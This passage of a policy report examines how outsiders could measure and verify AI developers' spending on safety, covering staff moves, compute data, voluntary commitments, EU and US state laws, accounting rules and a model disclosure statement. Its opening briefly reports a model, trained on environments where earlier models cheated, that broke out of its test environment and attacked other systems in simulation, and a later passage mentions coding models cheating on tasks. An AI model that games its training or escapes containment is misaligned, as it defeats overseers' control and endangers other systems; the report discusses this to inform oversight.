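A government or charity can use gaps like these to decide where its own money might do the most good, but the gaps can close. In August 2026, Anthropic described training one of its larger models on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. This is a model organism of misalignment, so by then the company was doing at least some research in an area that had looked neglected two years before. Readers still couldn't tell, even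 roughly, how many people had worked on the experiment.

### Announcements about moving staff

Developers sometimes publish their own numbers, usually when they move people to safety work. These announcements are more reliable than a search of job profiles because the company knows who moved. But they describe only a change, and outsiders can't calculate a total from that unless they also know the starting level, how long the change lasted and what work it covered.

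The best-documented case began in early April 2026, when Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

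Anthropic published this on 31 August, after most of the effort was over, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. A reader would reasonably add 150 people to Anthropic's current safety staff, although most had probably gone back to building products.

The amount of work depends heavily on how long the effort lasted. If all 150 engineers worked on it for three months, they contributed about 38 years of full-time work. If half of that went to reliability and privacy, which a developer might not count as safety, the figure drops to about 19. The headcount of 150 is correct in both cases, but an annual account of safety spending would include much less than 150 years of work.

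Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rough idea of its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months. Dividing the two gives 5,000 employees, and the true number should be somewhat higher because the $33 billion leaves out three of the 12 months. The 150 engineers would be about 3 percent of 5,000, although Anthropic was probably smaller in April. This estimate is crude, since the company may have used its average headcount or its headcount at the end of the period.

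Anthropic made a larger move in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

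The presence of senior leaders is encouraging because they may have enough influence to win arguments about chips and launch dates. The reported details don't include how many people already worked in these areas or when the new arrivals would return to their old jobs. The table shows how moving exactly 100 people would change three possible starting levels if Anthropic had 5,000 employees. The lowest level is Glass.ai's estimate, and the other two are invented.

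| Safety staff before the move | Safety staff after it | Increase | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 219 | 84% | From 2.4% to 4.4% |
| 300 | 400 | 33% | From 6% to 8% |
| 600 | 700 | 17% | From 12% to 14% |

Anthropic told the columnist in March that 119 was much too low, so the first row probably exaggerates the increase. But the company's statements are consistent with either of the other rows, so the announced increase could be modest or substantial relative to the existing effort.

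Adding the published numbers together (119 people in March, 150 in April, dozens more by November and then another 100) would give a meaningless total of around 400. Most of the 150 had returned to their earlier work, and some of the researchers who moved in the autumn may have already been counted in the spring. The figures also cover different activities: Glass.ai looked for safety work in general, while the April effort included reliability and privacy. Nobody has published how many safety staff left Anthropic or moved to other work during the year.

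Other statements contain no number. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. That phrase could describe the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for one week in July, or a much larger share of its employees' time.

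### Delays that outsiders can't observe

Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough to proceed.

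In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect a new model against theft. Tech Trenches treats this and the later statement as descriptions of the same delay, which seems likely. An outsider listing Anthropic's safety measures could easily have counted it twice.

The prospectus is nevertheless better evidence than the essay alone, because a company that makes false statements to investors takes a legal risk. This is why even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. Readers can be fairly confident that a delay happened, but they can't work out its cost, which depends on what Anthropic's researchers and chips did during the six weeks and how much revenue the company lost because a later model arrived late.

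Anthropic has also adopted a rule whose benefits wouldn't appear in any safety budget. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security researchers may use it during that time, and this head start could help them even without more chips or staff. But Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability, so it could relabel capability research as safety research.

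### What a change in compute can show

OpenAI has published figures showing where some of its compute went after a safety restriction. On 7 August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then its strongest model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved it into more secure computing environments. In the following week, OpenAI allocated 59.2 percent fewer graphics processors to models of Astra's class and 17.2 percent more to other classes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

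OpenAI's percentages contain more information than they seem to. Let *a* be the share of the analysed compute that Astra-class models had before the restriction, so that the other models had 1 − *a*. The increase for the others was 85 percent as large as the decrease for Astra, which means that

$$0.172 \times (1-a) = 0.85 \times 0.592 \times a$$

Solving this gives *a* ≈ 0.25. Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the analysed compute at the start of the week and about a tenth at the end, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

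This is useful evidence that restricting one model doesn't necessarily leave many chips idle. The Next Web treats it as a measure of how little such a restriction achieves inside a single company that wanted it to work. That may be too harsh, because the restriction was meant to contain Astra, and OpenAI did run much less of it that week. But the figures don't show an increase in safety spending, because the chips freed from Astra went to other classes of model, which OpenAI could have used for safety research, products or capability research. The figures are also shares of the workloads that OpenAI chose to analyse, so they can't be converted into an amount of compute. The company's 20 percent overhead for monitoring can't be converted either.

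Outsiders could work out Astra's starting share because OpenAI reported how the two changes compared in size. Anthropic could have let readers do the same for its staff by publishing one more number. If it had said that moving 100 people increased its safety staff by 40 percent, readers would have known that it started with 250.

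## What laws and commitments require about safety resources

Anthropic announced how many people it was moving to safety work, but not how many already did that work. None of the main rules for developers of the most advanced AI models appears to require the second number, or any other total for safety spending. The rules considered here are promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, a European Union code of practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Seoul promises and the EU code mention safety resources, but only the code requires companies to describe any of them to a regulator.

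### "Sufficient resources" in the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

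*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits its signatories to assigning "sufficient resources" to carry out their own safety commitments, but it gives no amount. A company with an undemanding safety framework therefore needs little money to keep this promise.

Companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they implement the earlier commitments, including the one on resources. They may withhold information that would increase risk or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs its benefit to society. Even then, they should share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

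On a plain reading, a company that publishes nothing about its safety resources should be able to say which exception applies. Neither exception would easily cover a total headcount. But the text doesn't say how much detail companies must give, so a company could argue that describing its safety teams is enough. The commitments are voluntary, and no authority can penalise a company for breaking them.

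### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large cyberattacks and people losing control of a model. Companies can show compliance by following the code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The people who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

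The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed requirement on resources of any of these texts. It requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources must include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

The people responsible for risk may work in several parts of the company. In the arrangement the code presumes adequate, the heads of research or product are responsible for the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but may not also run research or product development. The duty therefore covers both embedded safety work and dedicated teams.

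Safety resources must be "appropriate" to the risks, with no set minimum. Still, managers can't oversee how the company allocates compute to safety without some record of how the compute is used. A developer that plans all its compute as a single pool, as Anthropic does, would need additional records to show that it had met this duty.

Companies give two documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. One is their safety framework, which must be available to the office unredacted within five business days of being approved. The framework has to explain who is responsible for managing risk, but the code doesn't clearly require it to describe the resources those people have.

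A company must also write a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must describe the access and other resources the company gave the teams that evaluated the model. An appendix says these teams need adequate staff, compute and engineering support, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

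This is as close as any of the five texts comes to requiring disclosure of safety resources, but it covers only one kind of work. The invented developer described earlier would have to describe the resources for its dangerous-capability tests, but not for its alignment research or monitoring. The code also requires a description, not a number, so a company might try to satisfy it by writing that its evaluators had all the compute they needed.

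Companies must keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation to show the AI Office on request. A company's decision to halve its monitoring budget would probably belong in those records, but the AI Office would have to know enough to ask about it.

The public learns much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the evaluators' resources.

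Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It would probably struggle to prove that a company's safety budget was inappropriate, because the code's preamble says that a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently deserves recognition for advancing the field. This fits the argument for judging developers by results, and it makes low spending weak evidence of a violation.

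### Binding frameworks in California

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal governance. The ten subjects do not include how much money, staff or compute a developer devotes to safety.

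Developers must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Neither document has to mention resources. The summaries are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

SB 53 could still affect safety resources indirectly, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework said that safety research would receive at least 5 percent of research compute every quarter, the developer would break the law by providing less. A promise to monitor every AI agent would also indirectly require the developer to pay for enough monitoring.

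Whether a developer has complied with SB 53 can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model with high cybersecurity capability could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

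The allegation concerned safeguards, but a vague promise about resources would cause the same difficulty. If a developer promised "adequate" compute for safety in its framework, the state would have to prove that a particular amount was inadequate. A promise of 5 percent would be much easier to enforce, provided that the framework also defined safety research and total compute. The law gives developers a reason to avoid promising a specific share, because they can be penalised for missing it only if they have promised it.

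A developer could also withdraw the promise, but it would have to justify any material change and publish the new framework within 30 days of making it. Readers would then at least learn that the company had dropped its commitment. The rule for a ring-fenced budget is similar.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A false claim about safety spending could fall under this ban, but the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Claims about spending on chatbots' effects on mental health, for example, would usually fall outside the ban. The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company that claimed to spend "20 percent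 on safety" without saying what counts as safety or what the 20 percent is a share of could defend many different amounts.

Employees may be the most likely to notice a broken promise about resources. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation to the state's attorney general. A researcher who knew her team had not received compute promised in the framework could therefore report it, if her job fell within this definition. The people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's compute feared losing their jobs or shares, and such protection might have made some of them more willing to speak openly. It would not have helped contractors, whom legislators removed from these protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

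Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, or about $5 million an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 12 minutes of revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors would probably worry a company more.

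Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have made promises easier to check. One draft required the audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that date was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. A later California Legislature analysis lists the removal of the audits among the bill's amendments.

### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

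New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed final amendments that brought the law much closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill lists the same ten subjects for a developer's framework and also requires the developer to follow that framework (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle these subjects, which might produce more information about internal governance, but the law doesn't require a safety budget.

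New York differs more in what it could require later. The law creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets the regulator write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes a provision allowing the regulator to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. This seems broad enough to cover figures for safety staff or compute, so New York might be able to require them without a new law. A developer could challenge such a rule by arguing that spending reveals little about safety, or that the figures are trade secrets.

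Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, but it is unlikely to show what they spend on safety. It covers a company's identity, contacts and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which describes the amendments before they became law. The developers' fees fund the new office, so it should have some money to examine what they file.

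Davis Polk notes that the regulator's office and the state attorney general each enforce parts of the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*) and became law in July 2026.

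The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, and that the report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive them, according to a guide from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

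These descriptions don't require the auditor to add up safety spending, but an auditor might still comment on resources. If a company promised in its framework that specialists would review every dangerous-capability test, and two people had to review 300 tests in a month, a competent auditor could report that the control was unlikely to work. An auditor would have less reason to examine long-term alignment research, because a company can cut that research without violating any procedure in its framework.

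The Illinois General Assembly bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It sets the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion, so an audit under it would cover only part of what developers call safety.

| | What it requires on resources | Who sees the answer | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | "Sufficient resources" to carry out the company's own commitments | The public, with exceptions, and sometimes governments | Nobody |
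| **EU code** | Appropriate staff, money and compute, and a description of evaluators' resources | Mainly the AI Office | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| **California SB 53** | Nothing directly, but developers must keep any promise in their framework | The public sees the framework | The attorney general |
| **New York RAISE Act** | The same as California, though the regulator may add reporting rules | The public sees the framework | The regulator's office and the attorney general |
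| **Illinois SB 315** | Nothing directly, but an auditor checks compliance every year | The public sees a summary and a redacted audit report | The attorney general and possibly the emergency agency |

The last entry is uncertain because the descriptions of the Illinois law conflict. Carahsoft's guide names only the attorney general as an enforcer, while McDermott, writing before the governor signed the bill, also named the emergency agency.

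### What accounting rules ask for

Companies that sell shares to the public must also follow accounting rules, and the auditors who check compliance with them are much more experienced. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes these rules, and since the 1970s it has required companies to disclose the total research and development costs they expense in each period. Companies don't have to break down the total by the purpose of the research, so Anthropic could report its research costs in its S-1 without a figure for safety.

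A newer standard, which the board issued in November 2024, will require more detail. Public companies will have to show how much of each main expense on their income statement consists of employee pay, depreciation and a few other types of cost. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment, such as chips, over the years a company uses it. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so a company whose year starts in January will first use it in its annual report for 2027.

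Suppose a developer reports $1 billion in research and development costs under the new standard:

| Type of cost | Amount | Part spent on safety, which readers don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay | $300 million | $30 million |
| Depreciation | $100 million | $5 million |
| Other costs, including rented compute | $600 million | $35 million |
| **Total** | **$1 billion** | **$70 million** |

If the company moved half its safety spending to capability researchers and their chips, every published amount could stay the same, because costs are reported by type, such as pay or rented compute, and not by purpose. The new standard won't even show total compute for a developer that rents most of its chips, since rental payments to cloud companies will usually fall under other costs.

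A rule on segment reporting could matter more. Public companies report results for each segment, or main part, of their business, and they must now include significant expenses that they regularly report to the executive who allocates resources, usually the chief executive. If a developer regularly gave its chief executive a total for safety spending, and the amount was significant, it might have to publish that total. The rule could also discourage companies from producing one, since it doesn't cover expenses that aren't regularly reported to the chief executive.

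### Platforms that must count their moderators

The EU already requires some technology companies to publish staffing figures for one kind of safety work, content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months on the people they assign to finding and removing illegal or prohibited posts. They must break down the figures by official EU language and describe these people's qualifications, training and support.

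Requiring platforms to report their moderators by language makes the figures much more useful. A platform with 2,000 moderators might have only a few who can read Dutch or Bulgarian, and the total wouldn't show that. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to report safety staff by activity, so that readers could see if it had many product moderators but very few alignment researchers.

In March 2024, one of these reports showed that the social media platform X had almost 20 percent fewer moderators than in its previous report, and that its coverage had fallen from 11 EU languages to 7. In May, the European Commission demanded detailed information from X about the reductions. An outsider counting job profiles would probably have noticed the change later and had weaker evidence of it. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the act.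 Large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year.

The figures are still hard to compare between platforms. A moderator who works in three languages may appear in three rows, so adding the rows can overstate the total. Many English-speaking moderators also handle posts from outside the EU, and platforms have used different methods to decide which contractors and part-time staff to count. The Commission introduced standard templates to reduce these differences, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025.

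Standard templates can't show how well moderators work. A platform that replaced some moderators with better software would report fewer of them even if it removed harmful posts faster. The act partly addresses this by also requiring platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Accuracy is easier to estimate for moderation than for alignment research, because reviewers can count the mistakes in a sample of removed posts.

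### Boeing's minimum spending

A disclosure rule lets a company decide how much to spend on safety, but the US Justice Department set a minimum for Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving regulators about the flight-control software involved. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing met conditions that included investing at least $455 million in its compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing also agreed to pay a further fine and more compensation to the victims' families.

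A minimum in dollars is easier to check than a requirement for "sufficient" or "appropriate" resources. But, as with OpenAI's pledge, outsiders can't tell how much spending it adds without a figure for earlier or planned spending. If Boeing had already planned to spend $400 million on these programmes, the agreement would have added only $55 million. The full minimum was also only about 0.7 percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion.

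The minimum also combines three kinds of work: compliance, such as training staff to follow anti-fraud rules; quality control, such as inspecting rivets; and safety analysis, such as assessing whether a flight-control system could crash an aircraft. A company could meet the total while spending little on the work that mattered most. An AI developer with a similar agreement could spend the money on customer filters and legal staff and leave its alignment team unchanged.

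The most disputed part of the arrangement was who would check Boeing's compliance. Under an earlier plea deal, which a judge rejected in December 2024, an independent monitor would have done so. The 2025 agreement instead had Boeing hire an independent compliance consultant and left the Justice Department to decide whether the company had kept its promises. Victims' families objected that this was too weak. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the government's request, but wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

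## What a disclosure would need for outsiders to check it

The victims' families in the Boeing case objected to the choice of who would check the company's promises. For AI developers, most of the figures that outsiders would check don't exist yet.

No developer or regulator appears to have published a full specification for disclosing safety spending, so the one below is largely this report's own. Moreira Tomei and colleagues proposed the quarterly breakdown of compute by use, and the AI Futures Project proposed giving auditors the original records of safety jobs. The counting rule for mixed work, the record of refused requests and the way the parts fit together are new here, and address problems that arose with OpenAI's pledge and the European Union's climate tags.

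### The parts of the disclosure

The disclosure starts from a fixed list of activities instead of teams. If a monitor for a coding agent counts as safety work, it counts whether a safety team or the coding team built it. The list also has to state whether borderline cases count, such as the security department's work and the filters that check customers' requests. A company could reasonably leave out security if it says so.

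Every disclosed share needs a denominator and a period. The denominator should be all of the company's compute, staff or expenses, so that the company can't make the share look larger by choosing a smaller total. The period should be a full quarter. A company that gave safety 3 percent of its compute for twelve weeks and 15 percent for the remaining week could truthfully publish the 15 percent, although the average for the quarter was about 4 percent.

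A disclosure needs separate columns for money, staff and compute because an activity can use a lot of one and little of another. A group working on alignment theory may use almost no chips, while a few engineers can run a monitor that uses thousands.

A disclosure needs a separate line for work that serves both safety and other aims. On that line, the company would count only the cost that the safety part added to the project. It would also publish the size of the whole project and what the safety part would have cost by itself, which is the most that could count as safety spending. A company that hasn't made these estimates should write "not known" rather than zero.

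The spending lines in a disclosure should add up to the totals in the company's accounts. Tom's Hardware has already used Anthropic's filing to divide the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 into $2.38 billion for paying customers, an estimated $640 million at most for free users, and the rest for training, research and internal use. A safety line would divide these amounts further, and readers could check that the parts still added up to the published total. Accountants don't usually audit half-year figures, so the final check would have to wait for the annual accounts.

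When a company changes a definition, it should recalculate its past figures and publish the new figures alongside the old ones. It should also record how much compute people requested for safety work, how much they received and why managers refused the rest. OpenAI reportedly refused many of its Superalignment team's requests, but the public had no record of them.

### A model statement

An example of how this would look is the second year of the developer with 1,000 units of compute, when tagging hid the cut in its alignment research.

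The statement below covers one quarter of the second year, with figures for the same quarter a year earlier in brackets. The staff, money and request figures are invented too. They are based on a unit of compute costing $1 million and a full-time worker costing $200,000 a quarter.

| Activity | Compute (units) | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Money ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 15 (30) | 15 (25) | 18 (35) |
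| Dangerous-capability tests | 20 (20) | 15 (15) | 23 (23) |
| Monitoring | 100 (100) | 10 (10) | 102 (102) |
| Mixed training, safety part | 30 (25) | 30 (20) | 36 (29) |
| **All safety work** | **165 (175)** | **70 (70)** | **179 (189)** |
| Mixed training, remainder | 270 (225) | 120 (110) | 294 (247) |
| Serving customers | 320 (320) | 300 (300) | 380 (380) |
| Capability research and everything else | 245 (280) | 510 (520) | 647 (684) |
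| **Whole company** | **1,000 (1,000)** | **1,000 (1,000)** | **1,500 (1,500)** |
| **Safety share** | **16.5% (17.5%)** | **7% (7%)** | **11.9% (12.6%)** |

| Note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dedicated safety team | 35 units (50) and 30 staff (40), all in alignment research and dangerous-capability tests |
| Left out | Security that protects the whole company |
| Mixed training | The whole run used 300 units (250), of which at most 144 (120) could count as safety |
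| Changed definition | Monitoring now includes filters on customers' requests, which used 20 units in each quarter. Without them, all safety work used 145 units (155) |
| Safety requests | Staff asked for 60 units for research and tests in 20 requests. Managers granted 12 requests, for 35 units, and refused 8, for 25 units |
| Reasons for refusal | A product launch needed the chips (18 units), or the experiment wasn't ready (7 units) |
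| Accounts | The $1,500 million equals operating expenses for the quarter, which the auditor will examine at the end of the year |

The separate lines show that alignment research lost half its compute and ten people, while the safety part of mixed training gained ten people. A reader who saw only the staff total would miss this, because the total did not change. A product launch is a likely reason for the loss of compute, since the request record shows that managers refused 18 units because of it, slightly more than the 15 units that alignment research lost.

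The company could answer that mixed training made its models safer, and it might be right. If it counted as much spending toward safety as the rules allow, its safety share would have risen from 27 to 27.9 percent. But it would have to make that argument openly, and the same table would show its cut in alignment research.

### Claims that readers could disprove

Each part of the disclosure guards against a particular kind of false or misleading claim, and each can be evaded.

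| Part | A claim that readers could disprove | A claim that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of activities | Safety spending doubled, when the company had only added its security department | A capability project is alignment research, because its description fits the list |
| Denominator | Safety takes 12 percent of compute, when that is its share of one kind of research | The total is complete, when it omits chips that a partner runs for the company |
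| Full quarter | One unusually good week was typical | Spending was steady, when the company moved jobs between quarters |
| Separate units | A big monitoring bill means a big research staff | The team is as strong as before, when junior staff have replaced senior ones |
| Mixed work shown apart | Alignment research grew, when only mixed training did | Mixed training focused on the most serious risks |
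| Counting rule | A whole training run was safety work | Safety added a lot to the cost, based on an implausibly cheap comparison |
| Match with the accounts | Safety and product work each used the full cost of the same chips | A real cost had a safety purpose |
| Restated figures | A rise was real, when it came from a new definition | The definition is unchanged, when staff have begun to apply it more generously |
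| Refused requests | The safety team got all the compute it asked for | The team needed no more, when it had stopped asking |

Arithmetic checks would leave some claims untested, mostly those about what a project was for or how good it was. A company could pass every check and still spend its alignment budget on easy experiments. The disclosure therefore can't replace test results and risk reports, though it would show readers whether the effort behind them had shrunk.

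### Checking compute, staff and requests

Compute is the easiest of the three to check because computers record each job that runs on them. The developer would give every job a project code, and the checker would first compare the total chip-hours in the job records with the total available. For example, 10,000 chips could provide about 21.8 million chip-hours over 13 weeks. If the job records add up to 20.8 million, the checker would ask what happened to the other million. Some chips were probably idle or broken, but unrecorded jobs could also explain the gap. Invoices from cloud companies would show whether the developer had only 10,000 chips.

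The checker should then read the code and results of every very large job marked as safety work, and of a random sample of the rest. A simple random sample of all safety jobs could mislead, because a few jobs may use most of the compute. If 10 of 1,000 safety jobs used half of it, for example, a random sample of 50 would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. The checker should also sample jobs that the company did not mark as safety, since an honest company may have undercounted.

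An outside checker can use payroll records to confirm how many people work on a dedicated safety team and what they cost. For engineers embedded in other teams, the checker could choose 40 at random and compare a week of their time records with the code they changed and the jobs they ran. This would catch an engineer who recorded 20 hours of safety work in a week when she only fixed a payment page. It wouldn't show whether a particular repair to a coding agent was made for safety or for customers.

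Requests are harder to check because a manager can refuse one in conversation. The checker would interview researchers privately about what they had requested and what they had decided not to request, then compare their answers with the written record. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR proposed them for risk assessments, but they would be at least as useful for checking resources. They might also reveal unrecorded patterns, such as a team asking for little because it expects to be refused.

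### Why purpose is harder to verify than chips

Researchers have studied how governments could verify the use of compute, mainly to enforce rules on large training runs. According to Gan's summary of the main findings, compute can be detected and measured, and monitoring chips can verify whether a developer has followed those rules. That is enough to check the bottom line of the model statement and perhaps the division between training and serving customers, but not the safety lines.

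Suppose an engineer runs a coding model on 10,000 tasks and records every time it cheats. Most people would call the job safety research if she uses the results to study why models deceive people, but it looks more like product work if she uses them to train a coding model that customers will like better. She may do both, and she may not have decided when the job runs. The chips perform the same operations in every case, so measuring them could not reveal her intention.

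Even the line between research and serving customers can be unreliable. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could have an outside company use the developer's model to generate training data and send the data back. This would look like a sale to a customer but would help the developer build its next model. The group suggests banning developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data. Auditors with access similar to that of privileged employees would check the claimed uses, and interviews with potential whistleblowers would provide further evidence.

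The group also describes a fallback for safety research that a company keeps secret. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any resulting capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the required safety share according to those gains. In its own forecast, the group assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety research advances capability as much as an extra 5 percent devoted to capability research. Auditors would have to make a similar estimate, which would depend on expert judgement, and companies would have an obvious interest in a low estimate.

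A METR staff member argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if outsiders could see all AI research, they could almost trivially check whether developers followed an agreed practice, and that competitors' researchers would be especially good at spotting violations. But the writer admits that this would require companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China, so a limited system of outside auditing is more likely.

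### An opinion or a list of agreed checks

A company could ask accountants for two kinds of report on its statement. For an *audit opinion*, the auditor decides what to test and concludes whether the statement as a whole is correct in all important respects. For *agreed-upon procedures*, the company and the report's intended readers choose the tests in advance, and the accountant performs them and reports the results without an overall conclusion.

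For the model statement, a list of agreed checks might include these:

- Compare total chip-hours with the suppliers' invoices.
- Trace the 20 largest safety jobs to their project records.
- Match 30 members of the safety team to the payroll.
- Compare all eight refused requests with the original messages.

The report might show that 19 of the 20 jobs matched and that one request for 6 units was missing from the record. Readers would have to decide how much that mattered and notice if the list left out something important, such as the estimate for mixed training.

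An audit opinion is more useful to a reader who can't judge the details, but an auditor needs a clear standard to give one. Accountants have long-established rules for what counts as an operating expense, but there is no accepted rule for what counts as alignment research. Without one, an auditor could only confirm that the company had followed its own definition, and readers might wrongly conclude that the definition was sensible.

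An auditor's opinion on the total could also miss changes in small but important lines. If the auditor ignored errors below 5 percent of all safety compute, the model developer could be wrong by up to about 8 units, more than half of its alignment research compute. The auditor would need a separate error limit for each line.

For the first few years, agreed checks are probably the better choice for the safety lines, with an opinion on the company totals. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers considered whether they had received adequate information and tried to mark where their conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. This evidence included an internal survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. A reviewer of safety spending could also do this for the estimate of mixed training,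 where an accountant would have little to add.

### Who could do the checking

A good check would need both accountants, who know how to test payrolls and invoices, and AI evaluators, who are better able to judge whether an experiment is about safety.

Investors can't assume that a securities regulator has checked a company's disclosures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Anthropic's new shareholders also couldn't easily force it to publish more, because after the offering a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

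Independent evaluators are the most promising new candidates to check a disclosure. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give them access similar to that of employees. The leading American developers also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

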